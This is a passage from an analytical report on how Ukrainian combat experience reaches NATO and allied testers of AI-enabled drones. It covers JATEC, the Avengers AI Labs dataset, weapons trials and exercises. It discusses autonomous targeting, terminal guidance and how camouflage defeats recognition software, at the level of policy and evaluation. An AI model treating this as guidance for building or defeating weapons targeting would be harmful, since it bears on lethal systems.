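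NATO expected the centre to be fully operational in 2026, though officials gave this milestone different names and dates. In February Colonel Valerii Vyshnivskyi, JATEC's programme director and Ukraine's senior representative there, said the centre aimed to reach full operational capability by the end of June, according to Ukrinform's *JATEC’s innovative solutions are already instrumental in taking out Russian drones* (2026). On its website, JATEC promised a "Mission Capability Level" in the summer. A Danish major general took over from Ozga on 9 July, and JATEC's *Major General Christian-Brejner Ishøj Takes Over Command* (2026) mentioned a recent announcement that the centre was "now fully established".

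JATEC therefore probably reached its milestone roughly on time. It is less clear what the milestone required. The July statement uses neither of the earlier terms and gives no staff numbers or list of what the centre can now do.

### JALLC's reports and the age of a lesson

JATEC concentrates on the war in Ukraine, while JALLC collects lessons from across the alliance, including from its own exercises. JALLC was studying the war before JATEC existed and has been handing some of that work over to JATEC, including its relationship with Boryviter, a Ukrainian organisation that trains people in the defence sector and helps the army learn from experience.

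The JALLC product closest to what testers need is a yearly report on operational and tactical observations from the war, written for NATO's Joint Force Training Centre, which is also in Bydgoszcz. In a January newsletter, JALLC (2026) summarised the third edition, which covers manoeuvre, firepower, command and control, uncrewed systems and operations across several domains. The report found that Russia's electronic warfare, logistics and firepower had improved significantly in 2025. It concluded that cheap, mass-produced drones and constant jamming had reshaped the battlefield, and that NATO should include this in its training.

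These findings are sensible but too general for a test plan. An exercise planner who reads that Russian jamming has improved can cut off a unit's radios and see how its commander copes, but a tester needs the jammers' frequencies, power levels and distances. The full report may contain these details, but JALLC distributes it only through NATO's internal portals, one of them classified, so outsiders can't check.

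A lesson about one drone's camera or software also competes with many others for attention. NATO identifies nearly a thousand lessons a year through its lessons-learned portal, and JALLC's 2025 overview for senior leaders covered 21 issues. Another yearly report on the war, for the alliance's Military Committee, covers geopolitics, diplomacy and the defence industry.

JALLC's analyses typically take between six weeks and nine months. Kostiuk and colleagues warned that tactical lessons from Ukraine can go out of date within weeks, so even the fastest analyses may arrive too late for some purposes. Yearly reports add a further delay. If a report's observations are spread evenly over twelve months and it comes out at the end of that period, they are on average six months old at publication and 18 months old when the next edition replaces it. Fibre-optic drones went from a novelty to a standard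 weapon in the 18 months before the end of 2025.

The delay harms some lessons more than others. A list of jammed frequencies may be useless after a month, but the finding that a drone is most vulnerable before it locks onto its target should last much longer, because it follows from how terminal guidance works. Testers can still use a slow report to decide which functions to attack, but they would need a faster source to choose the settings.

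JALLC planned to close part of this gap in 2026 with Rapid Response Reports, a new product it intends to deliver "within weeks". It expected to produce the first one that year and review the idea at the end of the year. The newsletter doesn't name a topic for the first report. Faster reports would help only if the observations behind them also arrived quickly, and JALLC's production time doesn't include the weeks or months an observation may spend in Ukrainian headquarters.

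JATEC and its partners are working on a Lessons Learned Data Exploitation Platform, a shared database that would combine Ukrainian and allied experience and might reduce the delay described earlier. The Odessa Journal's *Compatibility of Ukraine and NATO* describes the project's founding conference. Ukraine's General Staff, land forces and defence ministry took part, along with Boryviter and representatives of NATO structures from seven countries. Working groups discussed what the platform should produce, how to collect and analyse information, and how it should move between users.

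All of these questions concern a system that did not yet exist. If it works, a tester might be able to look up individual failures instead of waiting for someone to summarise them. Its value would depend on what each entry contains. An entry such as "Drone lost near Pokrovsk, jamming suspected" would add little to newspaper reports, but one with the height, frequency, software version and last seconds of video could help a tester reproduce the failure. Those are also the details Ukraine has the strongest reasons to keep secret.

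### Innovation challenges as a second route

Ukrainian experience also reaches NATO through contests. In a NATO Innovation Challenge, Allied Command Transformation announces a military problem and invites companies to propose solutions. Since 2025, JATEC has helped run several challenges on problems from Ukraine, with Ukrainian experts on the jury. The most promising entries can go on to field trials.

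In spring 2025, Ukraine's General Staff asked for help against glide bombs and fibre-optic drones, which led to the first two contests. A glide bomb has wings and a guidance kit, so an aircraft can release it far from the target. Jammers can't stop fibre-optic drones, so the army needed better ways to find them and shoot them down.

| Problem | Selected entries | Trials and use |
|---|---|---|
| Glide bombs, 2025 | Guidance software by Alta Ares (France), an interceptor drone by Tytan (Germany), a "drone wall" by Atreyd (France) | Tests in France in October 2025; later combat use against drones |
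| Fibre-optic drones, 2025 | A radar by KMB Telematics (Canada), gun turrets by Sentradel (US) and DONS (Ukraine) | In February 2026, turret trials were due in Germany and Ukraine |
| Medical evacuation under drone attack, 2025 | Three medical devices | Not in operational use by February 2026 |
| Airfield denial, 2026 | A Ukrainian AI targeting module came third | No trial reported |

The glide-bomb project began in March 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *JATEC and NATO Allied Command Transformation test new solutions*, and reached a test range in France seven months later. There, a radar found and tracked a dummy target, and Tytan's interceptor flew at it along a path AI software had calculated beforehand. Ukrinform reports that the interceptor hit the target.

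This was a reasonable test of whether the radar, software and drone could work together. It provides much less evidence of how the interceptor would perform against a target that changed course or tried to deceive its sensors. After the test, Vandier was due to assess whether the technology was mature enough for Ukraine and NATO countries to adopt. His assessment would be one of the few NATO documents traceable directly to a Ukrainian request, but it doesn't appear to be public.

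The project has not yet solved the problem the General Staff posed. Vyshnivskyi acknowledged in late 2025 that the interceptor could not shoot down glide bombs, although it had proved effective against Shahed drones attacking Kyiv. One likely reason is that glide bombs fly much faster than propeller-driven drones and have no hot engine for a thermal camera to follow.

By February 2026, JATEC had passed both the interceptor and the Alta Ares guidance system to Ukraine. Two Ukrainian interceptor drones, the Elf and the Bahnet, now use the guidance. Officials describe its combat successes against the Shahed, the Gerbera and the SuperCam reconnaissance drone as "confirmed". In the ministry's review of the year, however, the confirmation comes from Alta Ares. The review also doesn't give the number of launches, so readers cannot calculate a hit rate.

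The fibre-optic contest took longer to produce results. In February 2026 Sentradel was finishing tests of its turret in the United States and expected to begin field trials in Ukraine in late March or early April. DONS was due to demonstrate its own in Germany. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence calls the Sentradel turret autonomous and AI-enabled, so a trial in Ukraine could show how well its software recognises small, low-flying drones against real backgrounds. The winners of these two contests were also negotiating contracts through NATO's trust fund for Ukraine (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *AI solutions against Shahed drones, a ‘drone wall’, and autonomous defence systems*, 2026).

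In September 2026, a Ukrainian company came third of more than 60 entries in a NATO contest on "persistent airfield denial" (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian AI targeting module placed third among 60-plus entries in NATO contest*). The name suggests the aim was to keep an enemy airfield out of use for a long time. Crews at Russian airbases have put tyres on bombers and painted false aircraft on the concrete, so a targeting module for this task ought to face both. Third place shows that the jury liked the proposal, but not whether anyone tested the module against such tricks.

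Testers can learn from the contests mainly which threats Ukrainian forces could not handle with what they had. The contests are less useful as evidence about performance, because NATO and the companies announce winners and successes but usually don't explain what happened to entries that failed a trial. The glide-bomb project is a partial exception, only because Vyshnivskyi was frank about it.

### Two AI models in Vilnius

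In October 2026 JATEC presented two AI models at a three-day seminar in Vilnius. Allied Command Transformation had developed the models with Ukraine's armed forces. About 30 NATO experts and Ukrainian military analysts attended, according to Ukraine's General Staff.

The first, Model No. 13, forecasts where and when Russia will use drones near the front, and which types (Vivdych, *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks*, 2026). It uses data on earlier attacks, the weather and the current situation (h.ua, *JATEC представив розроблені спільно з НАТО ШІ-моделі для ЗСУ*, 2026). After tests on real data, Ukraine's defence ministry considers the model ready to connect to the army's situational-awareness systems.

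Model No. 32 is less advanced. It drafts artillery plans from the mission, the available guns and ammunition, the firing positions and any restrictions. It discards plans that supply, ballistics or range make impossible, then ranks the rest. Ukrainian forces have received a prototype to test and may extend it to more units if it works.

Neither model has a published accuracy figure, and for the forecasting model even a high one could mislead. If Russian drones attacked a sector on 80 days out of 100, a rule that predicted an attack every day would be right 80% of the time without any AI. The model is useful only insofar as it beats such simple rules. Its testers should also train it on data up to a certain date and check its forecasts against later months. If they split the dates at random, the model can learn from attacks that came after the ones it has to predict, which is impossible in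 real use.

Distribution shift is a risk here too. A Russian commander who suspects that Ukraine is forecasting attacks from past patterns can change launch times or routes, and the forecasts will be wrong until the model has enough new data. The artillery planner can rank its options perfectly and still recommend a strike on a decoy if someone has reported the decoy as a real target.

Sharing models may also let Ukraine and NATO cooperate without moving much secret data. In 2025, JATEC's projects delivered other AI models to Ukraine's forces for testing on real-world data, and some of this work concerned the accuracy of target identification. If the data stay in Ukraine and only the model is transferred, NATO doesn't need to receive the underlying footage or logs. Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs platform works on a similar principle for companies. Neither side has said where the Vilnius models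 were trained, so it is unclear whether they followed this pattern.

The data behind Model No. 13 may be more useful to testers than its forecasts. Records of which drones Russia uses, where, when and in what weather would help them build a threat portrayal that represents each drone in proportion to its actual use, instead of giving every known drone equal weight. NATO has not announced any plan to share the data with test centres.

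### The missing classified channel

In his February 2026 interview, Vyshnivskyi said the largest obstacle was that Ukraine and NATO still had no system for exchanging classified information. He said JATEC's top priority for the year was a secure channel that would let Ukraine's defence ministry and General Staff share information with NATO bodies in real time, which they could not yet do.

NATO may still have known some Ukrainian secrets, since Ukrainian officers work at JATEC, others visit it, and individual governments have their own arrangements with Kyiv. The people involved can explain that a certain kind of drone has started to miss its targets, but they can't easily deliver the thousands of flight logs and video recordings that a tester would need to find out why.

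The most useful evidence is likely to be classified. A recording of a drone that failed to recognise a striped truck, for example, would be as useful to Russia as to allied developers. If Ukrainian officials have no approved way to send the recording, their safest choice is to send a summary without the details. NATO's analysts might then learn that camouflage sometimes works, but not which pattern, at what distance or against which software. This is an inference from the lack of an approved channel, as no official has described what JATEC leaves out of its reports.

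To use Ukrainian data on a large scale, NATO needs somewhere to store it, permission to put classified material there, and a link from Ukraine. By late 2025, it had made the most progress on storage. Goffus said in November 2025 that Ukraine had a lot of data to share and that NATO had all the equipment for a cloud system to hold it. He hoped the system would start operating in January 2026.

Getting the system accredited was harder. NATO accredits a system when it formally accepts that the system is secure enough for information of a given classification. Goffus said NATO had no policy for accrediting this one, because its existing tools were designed to protect networks and it wanted an approach suited to the cloud. The older approach relies heavily on guarding a network's boundary, but many users share the same computers in a cloud, so the controls have to follow each user and each piece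 of data. Goffus planned to learn from American companies that already ran classified clouds for the US government.

Around the same time, NATO's communications agency gave Google a contract worth several million dollars for a classified cloud at JATEC, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud*. This is probably all or part of the project Goffus described. The system includes translation and other AI tools and is air-gapped (not connected to the internet). Neither side published a timetable beyond installation "in the coming months".

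An air gap protects data inside the cloud but makes it harder to add data. Without an approved link, someone has to carry the files to Bydgoszcz and load them by hand. A classified cloud therefore doesn't replace the channel and may make it more necessary.

Breaking Defense also cites a study by the Royal United Services Institute, which found that political, procedural, legal and technical differences were holding back cloud systems across NATO. NATO members don't agree on what makes a cloud "sovereign", or properly under a government's control. A solution for JATEC alone might avoid some of these disputes, but they would come up again as soon as JATEC tried to pass the data to 32 national governments.

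In January 2026 JATEC's board approved the next stage of the plan for secure exchange. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine promised in *Innovation, analytics, education, medicine, and NATO interoperability* (2026) that a secure communications system between Ukraine and JATEC would follow that year. A month later Vyshnivskyi said that the first pilot systems should be working by the end of 2026.

By early December neither NATO nor Ukraine appeared to have announced that the pilot had begun. The news in July that JATEC was "fully established" doesn't show that it had, because Vyshnivskyi had given the channel a later deadline than the centre. In the first days of December JATEC held its first conference, in Warsaw, with more than 160 participants from 35 countries. UNN's *НАТО и Украина определили приоритеты военного сотрудничества на 2027 год* (2026) covers training, compatibility between Ukrainian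 and allied forces, and new weapons, but doesn't mention the channel.

The pilot could still meet its deadline, and officials might start it without announcing it. It could also be late, as the cloud may have been. Even a successful pilot would probably connect only a few offices at first, so test centres would wait longer for access.

### Ukrainian experts in NATO's counter-drone tests

The clearest public evidence that JATEC's work influences tests comes from the Layered Counter-UAS Initiative (LCI-X), a series of events on defence against drones, or uncrewed aerial systems (UAS). Allied Command Transformation runs the series in three-month cycles so that it can test systems, change them and retest them.

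The first event, held at the Capu Midia range in Romania in April 2026, brought together around 500 people and 215 technical systems, according to JATEC's *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative (LCI-X) is Building NATO’s Approach to a Fast-Moving Threat* (2026). NATO Allied Command Transformation controlled the attacking drones, which imitated Russian tactics and equipment. The defenders used sensors, jammers, spoofers, interceptors and machine guns. JATEC advised the people who played the enemy, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *JATEC helped integrate Ukrainian battlefield scenarios into NATO exercises*.

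JATEC was more directly involved in the second event, held in Finland in June. Its experts helped write the enemy's scenario for fixed-wing and FPV drones and supervised the FPV crews, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *NATO tests a new counter-drone system using Ukraine's combat experience*. About ten companies took part, and their equipment had to work together under realistic jamming and spoofing.

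Ukrainian experience had therefore reached at least one NATO test programme within about 16 months of JATEC's opening. It came mainly through people, which partly gets around the missing channel. An expert who knows how Russian crews approach a target can correct a drone pilot on the spot, without sending a classified file. But the knowledge may leave with the expert. Unless the organisers record the routes, heights and jamming settings, another test centre can't repeat the scenario or compare its results.

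The events also covered only some of the ways to defeat an AI-enabled system. They tested defences against drones, some of which may use trained models to find or follow their targets. The defenders in Finland intercepted drones only virtually, so the event could show whether a sensor had detected a drone and passed on its position, but not whether an interceptor's camera would have stayed locked on the drone until impact. None of the public accounts mentions decoys, paint or any other attempt to deceive recognition software.

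No public document shows that a JATEC report has changed the test plan of a national organisation, such as the German military's test centre in Meppen. This is fairly weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because national testers may have access to NATO's internal portals and rarely publish the threats they test against. A government that had changed its tests because of a secret Ukrainian report would also have good reason not to announce it.

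Manufacturers may have an easier route to the information. In June 2026 Ukrinform reported that JATEC was giving practical battlefield information to the alliance's defence industry so that companies could improve their weapons. This should improve products, but it could put testers at a disadvantage. If a company knows which Russian jammers JATEC has described and the government's testers don't, the company can prepare for those jammers and claim that its product resists jamming in general. The testers would need at least the same information, and preferably some that the company hadn't seen.

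DIANA, NATO's accelerator for new defence technology, may provide a more formal link to testing. NATO (2026) announced that DIANA had signed a memorandum with Ukraine on 29 October 2026 on developing and testing technologies together. The announcement doesn't name any test sites or systems.

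## What do governments and companies obtain through bilateral links?

Ukraine can share data with one government at a time without waiting for NATO's classified channel. Since March 2026 it has had rules that allow approved partners to train AI models on combat footage, and since July 2025 foreign companies have been able to try their equipment with Ukrainian soldiers. The AI training scheme mainly helps developers. The equipment trials can produce the kind of record a tester needs, but the record often goes to the company that made the equipment.

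### The March 2026 resolution

On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers adopted Resolution No. 310, which launched an "experimental project" in military AI. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a guide to the new rules by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, explains that the defence ministry may give companies and foreign defence authorities access to its software, which they can use to train AI models, test them and assess their quality.

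A company applies by letter and must show that it has no links with Russia and is not under sanctions. The ministry reviews the proposal within 30 days. If the ministry approves, they sign an agreement that sets out where and for how long the company may use the software, whether it pays, and how the ministry will check compliance. Ukrainian companies pay nothing. A foreign defence ministry needs a treaty or an access agreement with Ukraine.

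The resolution forbids direct access that would let a user copy, extract or pass on the ministry's images and video. It also classifies AI models as military goods, and Asters notes that international transfers remain subject to Ukrainian export controls. A foreign company may therefore need Ukraine's permission to export a model it has trained there.

### How Avengers AI Labs works

Partners do this training on the Avengers AI Labs platform. A defence ministry innovation centre developed the platform and also built DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, which gives units a shared digital map of the battlefield. In August 2025 the defence minister authorised the use of DELTA at every level of the armed forces, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

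Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors at the front collect the images, according to the British Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026), and most of the data reaches the platform through DELTA. Annotators then mark the position and type of each object, including tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. Ukraine's announcements don't explain who labels the images or how often anyone checks the labels. This matters for testing because a wrong label can cause a model's correct answer to be scored as an error.

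Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The length of the delay and the details removed are not public. If the delay were three months, pictures of the first striped trucks, which appeared at the end of May 2026, would have reached partners at the end of August. Removing dates and places would protect units but make it harder for testers to work out which Russian countermeasures were in use when a picture was taken.

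Finally, the partner trains its model inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. It needs to take away only the finished model, which can run on a drone without the training images.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published in August 2026, describes two common uses for these models. One is autonomous terminal guidance. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry doesn't specify whether that logic includes a person's approval.

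### Frames, detections and video streams

Public figures for the dataset's size differ because they measure different things. The ministry reports 5 million annotated frames, or single images. Livingstone also mentions sensor data covering millions of object detections, and Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine Avengers Battlefield Dataset to Twelve Firms* (2026) puts the number of detections at more than 6 million.

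The two figures are compatible because a single frame showing three tanks would count as three detections. If all the detections came from the 5 million frames, there would be about 1.2 per frame. Livingstone's wording suggests that some may come from separate sensor data, which would lower the average. Neither figure is a count of different vehicles, because one tank filmed for a minute can appear in hundreds of frames.

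According to the ministry, a third figure, 100,000 video streams a month, is the number that a detection system trained on the dataset processes in DELTA. DroneXL (2026) instead describes it as the number that Avengers AI Labs takes in. Most of that video has probably never been annotated. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would make only about 56 hours of continuous video, far less than the "millions of hours" of footage that Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* refers to.

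Five million frames also provide less variety than one might expect. When the Cabinet adopted the resolution, the then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described the collection as millions of frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. If that was still roughly true in August, each flight supplied 50 to 500 frames on average. Many of those would show the same vehicle in the same field under the same light, so the number of flights would be a better guide to the amount of independent evidence.

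The ministry says its own detection system finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, by day and night. It doesn't explain how it counted the targets that the system missed. If human annotators counted the targets, a well-hidden vehicle that both they and the software missed would not lower the score. The ministry also gives no false-alarm rate, and a system could reach 70% while flagging many objects that aren't targets, such as tractors. The figure applies to video analysis in DELTA, which probably runs on much more powerful computers than an attack drone can carry.

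### Britain's agreement

Britain was the first foreign country to join the platform. In the *UK-Ukraine 100 Year Partnership Declaration* (2025), the two governments had already promised to exchange "practical experience". In June 2025 they agreed to feed technology datasets from the front into British production lines, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). On 24 August 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an AI partnership that included access to Avengers AI Labs.

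A month later, on 25 September, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose ways of using it. Defence Secretary Wes Streeting called this "world-first access to real battlefield data" in a government statement that Livingstone quotes. Livingstone notes, however, that Ukraine had shared combat data for AI training with allies before; the new part was access to the machine-learning platform itself.

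The ministry particularly wanted technology that keeps working when communications are degraded or satellite navigation is unavailable. Großwald adds that proposals must serve both countries and that the government named no contract value. The aim is to develop AI models for drone swarms, according to dpa-AFX's *British Companies To Access Key Ukraine Data To Develop AI Drone Swarms* (2026). Annotated frames could teach each drone to recognise a tank, but they would help much less in teaching the drones to divide up targets while a jammer interrupts their links to each other.

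Großwald expected Britain to choose the companies within weeks, but by early December, ten weeks after the invitation, the government did not appear to have published their names.

Three other British companies, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, were already involved in two pilot projects. One uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that can detect intruders at a military base, and the other is on low-power AI chips for drones and robots. Neither would show how a recognition model copes with deception. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source as saying that Britain was considering the data for identifying targets and supporting decisions, which is a more relevant use.

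### What the platform offers a tester

Testers can't measure how good a model is with images the developer used to improve it, because the model may do well on images it has already seen and badly on new ones. They therefore use a held-out test set, which the developer never sees.

Neither Ukraine nor Britain has announced a held-out set for Avengers AI Labs. DroneXL reports that British companies and researchers will get the data to "train and test" military AI models. But a company's test of its own model on images from the platform is not an independent check, even if the company keeps those images out of training.

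Ukraine could provide such a check without releasing any images. A company would submit its finished model, the platform would run it on withheld frames, and the buyer would receive the score. Resolution No. 310 already allows quality assessment, so this would apparently need no new law. The organisers would have to withhold whole flights, however, rather than randomly chosen frames. With 100 frames per flight and a tenth withheld at random, almost every flight would appear in both the training and the test data, and a model could score well by memorising a particular tank in a particular field.

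Even a properly sealed set would mainly test recognition. UK Defence Journal points out that Ukraine's operational data comes from conditions that are hard to reproduce in peacetime testing, which is an advantage. The Dutch researchers who measured the effect of camouflage had to rely mostly on ground-level close-ups, while the Ukrainian frames come largely from drones and show the distances, blur and backgrounds that a drone's software has to handle.

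An annotated frame may show a tank with a box around it, but it does not record what happened to the drone. To investigate a failed lock, a tester would need continuous video, the software's output for each frame, the state of the radio link and the result of the attack. To investigate jamming, the tester would also need frequencies and signal strengths. No public description of Avengers AI Labs mentions any of these. Flights that lost their video early may also have left few frames to annotate.

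Some of this information may exist elsewhere in DELTA. The Ukrainian defence ministry says the system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day. A record of which attacks missed and why would be more useful to testers, but the ministry has not announced that partners can see one.

Deception falls between the two kinds of data, because a properly labelled picture can show it. An image of a striped truck labelled only "truck" helps a developer train a detector to find striped trucks, but a tester who wants to compare striped and plain trucks needs a label that separates them. The published list of targets mentions neither camouflage nor decoys, though it may be incomplete. The Dutch team had only 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles. If one Avengers frame in a hundred showed a camouflaged vehicle, testers would have 50,000 such frames, and searching for them might be the easiest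 way to make the platform more useful for testing.

A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, comes closer to a test resource for one type of weapon, the interceptor. Brave1, Ukraine's defence-innovation programme, built it with several state bodies and the American software company Palantir. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access and can use it to validate models as well as train them, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The data includes ordinary and thermal images of flying targets, taken in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. With those conditions labelled, a tester could check whether an interceptor's software gets worse at night or in cloud. But the ministry describes access for Ukrainian companies, not for allied test centres, and does not mention a sealed test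 set here either.

Resolution No. 310 allows foreign defence authorities to use the ministry's software, but Britain's September invitation was for companies. As with JATEC's briefings to industry, these companies could end up knowing more than the government's testers. Britain could avoid this by giving its testers an account on the platform and asking Ukraine to reserve some flights for them.

### Trials of foreign equipment in Ukraine

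Foreign companies can also learn how their equipment fails by bringing it to Ukraine. Brave1 launched the Test in Ukraine programme in July 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that allied governments could hand over prototypes, including electronic-warfare and AI products, and receive a detailed report on how the prototypes performed. The German company Diehl was the first participant, according to Digital State, a Ukrainian government website.

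About 45 foreign companies had applied to test weapons in Ukraine by August 2025, according to DefenseMirror's *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine*. In 2026 Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told United24 Media that dozens were running tests, some of them on the battlefield. Others use a proving ground in near-combat conditions, so a system "tested in Ukraine" has not necessarily faced a Russian jammer. Some companies receive battlefield data as well as soldiers' comments. One participant was Occam Industries, a British start-up that makes AI software for drones.

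In June 2026 the Cabinet gave these trials a firmer legal basis with Resolution No. 829, which also created a grant competition called Brave 1 International. A foreign government or its representative can help pay for new technology, and a Ukrainian military unit then tests it in combat or at a demonstration. Resolution No. 489 of April 2026 separately lets the defence ministry buy small quantities of new weapons, including foreign ones, for trials by combat units.

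| Route | Who runs the trial | What happens to the results |
|---|---|---|
| Test in Ukraine, independent | The foreign company, with access to front-line users | The company gathers them itself |
| Test in Ukraine, delegated | Brave1 | The company receives a structured report with performance analysis |
| Brave 1 International | A Ukrainian military unit | The unit, Ukraine's Innovation Development Fund, the foreign partner and the developer each receive a signed report |
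| Combat trials under Resolution No. 489 | Ukrainian military units | Ukraine uses the report to decide whether to adopt the product |

Brave 1 International has the best sharing rule for a government tester. The foreign partner gets its own copy of the report, signed by the unit's commander, so it doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's version. The public learned of the HX-2's early problems in Ukraine mainly from leaked documents. Under a rule like this, the government paying for the product would at least learn of such problems. However, Ukraine's secrecy laws still apply to restricted information, and the rule does not specify what the report must contain.

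Resolution No. 489 is more specific about evidence. Asters writes that a trial report may include log files, video, radio intercepts and technical reconnaissance data. These are close to the failure records missing from Avengers AI Labs. An analyst with a drone's log and a radio intercept from the same minute might be able to tell whether jamming or a faulty radio cut the drone's link. But attaching such records is optional, and Asters mentions no right for foreign governments to see them.

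Results from these routes may also be hard to compare. Resolution No. 829 exempts trials under Test in Ukraine and Brave 1 International from Ukraine's ordinary procedure for testing weapons. The exemption saves time, but two units could then test similar drones at different distances and count hits differently. A foreign government would need to agree on the measurements before the trial, because missing data may be impossible to recover afterwards.

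### Agreements with Denmark, Poland, Germany and the United States

Most of the other documented agreements concern production, training or software, and only some of the knowledge they transfer would help a tester. *Combat mass and speed* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reports that Denmark agreed on 6 October 2025 to let Ukrainian companies set up joint production there and to exchange technology. After drones entered their airspace that September, Denmark and Poland also invited Ukrainian specialists to help train their troops.

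Denmark pioneered the Danish model, in which a foreign government pays Ukrainian manufacturers to supply Ukraine's army. Jacoby (2026), in *Partnering with Ukraine*, examines this model alongside a handful of government-sponsored joint ventures, which Kyiv calls "Build With Ukraine", and describes the initiatives as "fledgling". Engineers at a Danish factory that makes a Ukrainian drone will probably learn about its faults because they have to fix them, but Danish testers don't necessarily get the combat records behind each design change.

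Germany and Ukraine have agreed on a partnership to digitalise defence from 2026 to 2028, dev.ua reports. The partnership could include data from systems such as DELTA, but the announcement does not establish that German testers will receive any. Diehl's trial is a more concrete link, although the German government would depend on Diehl to share the results unless it had arranged otherwise.

Palantir's work on Brave1 Dataroom is the clearest American link to these data platforms. Palantir's role in building it doesn't in itself give the US government access to the images, and no public agreement appears to offer American testers a sealed test set or failure logs.

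Ukraine has meanwhile made it easier to export the weapons themselves. On 1 July 2026, the Cabinet approved a simplified export procedure for countries that have signed "Drone Deals" on producing, supplying and jointly developing drones, as Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine introduces a special mechanism for arms exports* explains. The defence ministry can also license state-owned military inventions to companies under another new procedure, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). An ally that buys a Ukrainian drone can test it at home against its own jammers and decoys, which may be more informative than a secondhand report from the front.

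### Why Kyiv bargains with the data

Ukraine depends on foreign money and weapons, and combat data is one of the few things it has that its allies can't produce themselves. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) links the March decision to Kyiv's efforts to keep allies interested and funding the country in the fifth year of full-scale war. Fedorov called the arrangement "win-win" because partners would get realistic data and Ukraine would get better autonomous systems sooner. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko said companies' demand for the data was high, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026).

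The download ban protects Ukraine's bargaining position as well as its secrets. If Britain could copy all 5 million frames, Ukraine would have little to offer except updates, and it couldn't stop the copy from spreading. By controlling access, Ukraine can limit each agreement to a certain period and territory, charge foreign users, and sign similar agreements with other countries. The data also loses value as Russian equipment and camouflage change, which gives partners a reason to renew.

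The Prime Minister's Office promises Ukraine the help of British universities, researchers and technology companies "in return" for access to the data. DroneXL includes in the exchange Britain's decision to let the missile manufacturer MBDA release classified information about British components of the long-range SCALP missile. But the government's statement presents that decision as an earlier announcement, and UK Defence Journal describes it as a separate authorisation. The timing suggests that the two governments saw the data access and the missile decision as parts of one relationship, but there is no public evidence that Ukraine made the missile information a condition of access to the data.

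Kyiv would find records of failure harder to trade than pictures of tanks, which reveal fairly little about Ukraine's weaknesses. A log of failed locks would be valuable to Russia and could put off buyers just as Ukraine is trying to export its drones. Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Gosselin-Malo that European companies would find combat performance data hugely valuable, but that Ukraine's partners would have to offer incentives such as joint market opportunities and protection for intellectual property. An ally that wants the failure records will probably have to negotiate for them separately.

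## What happened when Ukrainian operators played the enemy in allied exercises?

An ally that can't see Ukraine's records of failed attacks can instead invite Ukrainian crews to play the enemy against its troops in exercises. Ukrainians have done this in at least four large exercises since May 2025 and reportedly won all four easily. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, called them "a very serious opponent" in an April 2026 interview, according to Gwara Media.

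| Exercise | Ukrainian part | Published scoring rule | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog, Estonia, May 2025 | A team of about 10, among other opposing units | None | 17 armoured vehicles and 30 other strikes in half a day |
| REPMUS, Portugal, September 2025 | Command of a multinational enemy fleet | A drone wins if it locks onto its target before the defenders detect it | The enemy side won all five scenarios |
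| Combined Resolve, Germany, April–May 2026 | Crews from the 412th Regiment | A drone that hovers over a vehicle or comes within a set distance destroys it | A US armoured brigade "eliminated" |
| Aurora 26, Sweden, May 2026 | 15 soldiers, six in the field at a time | None | More than 30 pieces of equipment |

The exercises are good evidence that allied units were unprepared for drones. They are much weaker evidence about AI-enabled systems, because people piloted many of the drones and nobody was testing how a trained model fails.

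### Hedgehog and Aurora 26

The Hedgehog 2025 exercise involved more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Defeated NATO Combat Group During Joint Exercises*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes one scenario in which several thousand soldiers, including troops from a British brigade and an Estonian division, attempted a mechanised attack. About ten Ukrainians opposed them and mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in half a day.

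Khomenko and Frolova summarise the Ukrainian units' later explanation in *Ukrainian Drone Operators Crushed NATO Troops During Exercises. Here's How*. Reconnaissance crews found the targets, and bomber and FPV crews then struck them. The operators had noticed that armoured vehicles moved in large columns with little concealment, the infantry didn't spread out, and nobody checked the routes for mines. Almost any drone could have exploited these mistakes.

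The most quoted result, that the enemy side eliminated "two battalions in a day", comes from Aivar Hanniotti of the Estonian Defence League, who led a different opposing unit of about 100 Estonians and Ukrainians. Gwara Media attributes the two battalions to the Ukrainians, as if the ten-person team had eliminated both. The seventeen armoured vehicles credited to that team are little more than one company's worth, so it can't account for two battalions by itself.

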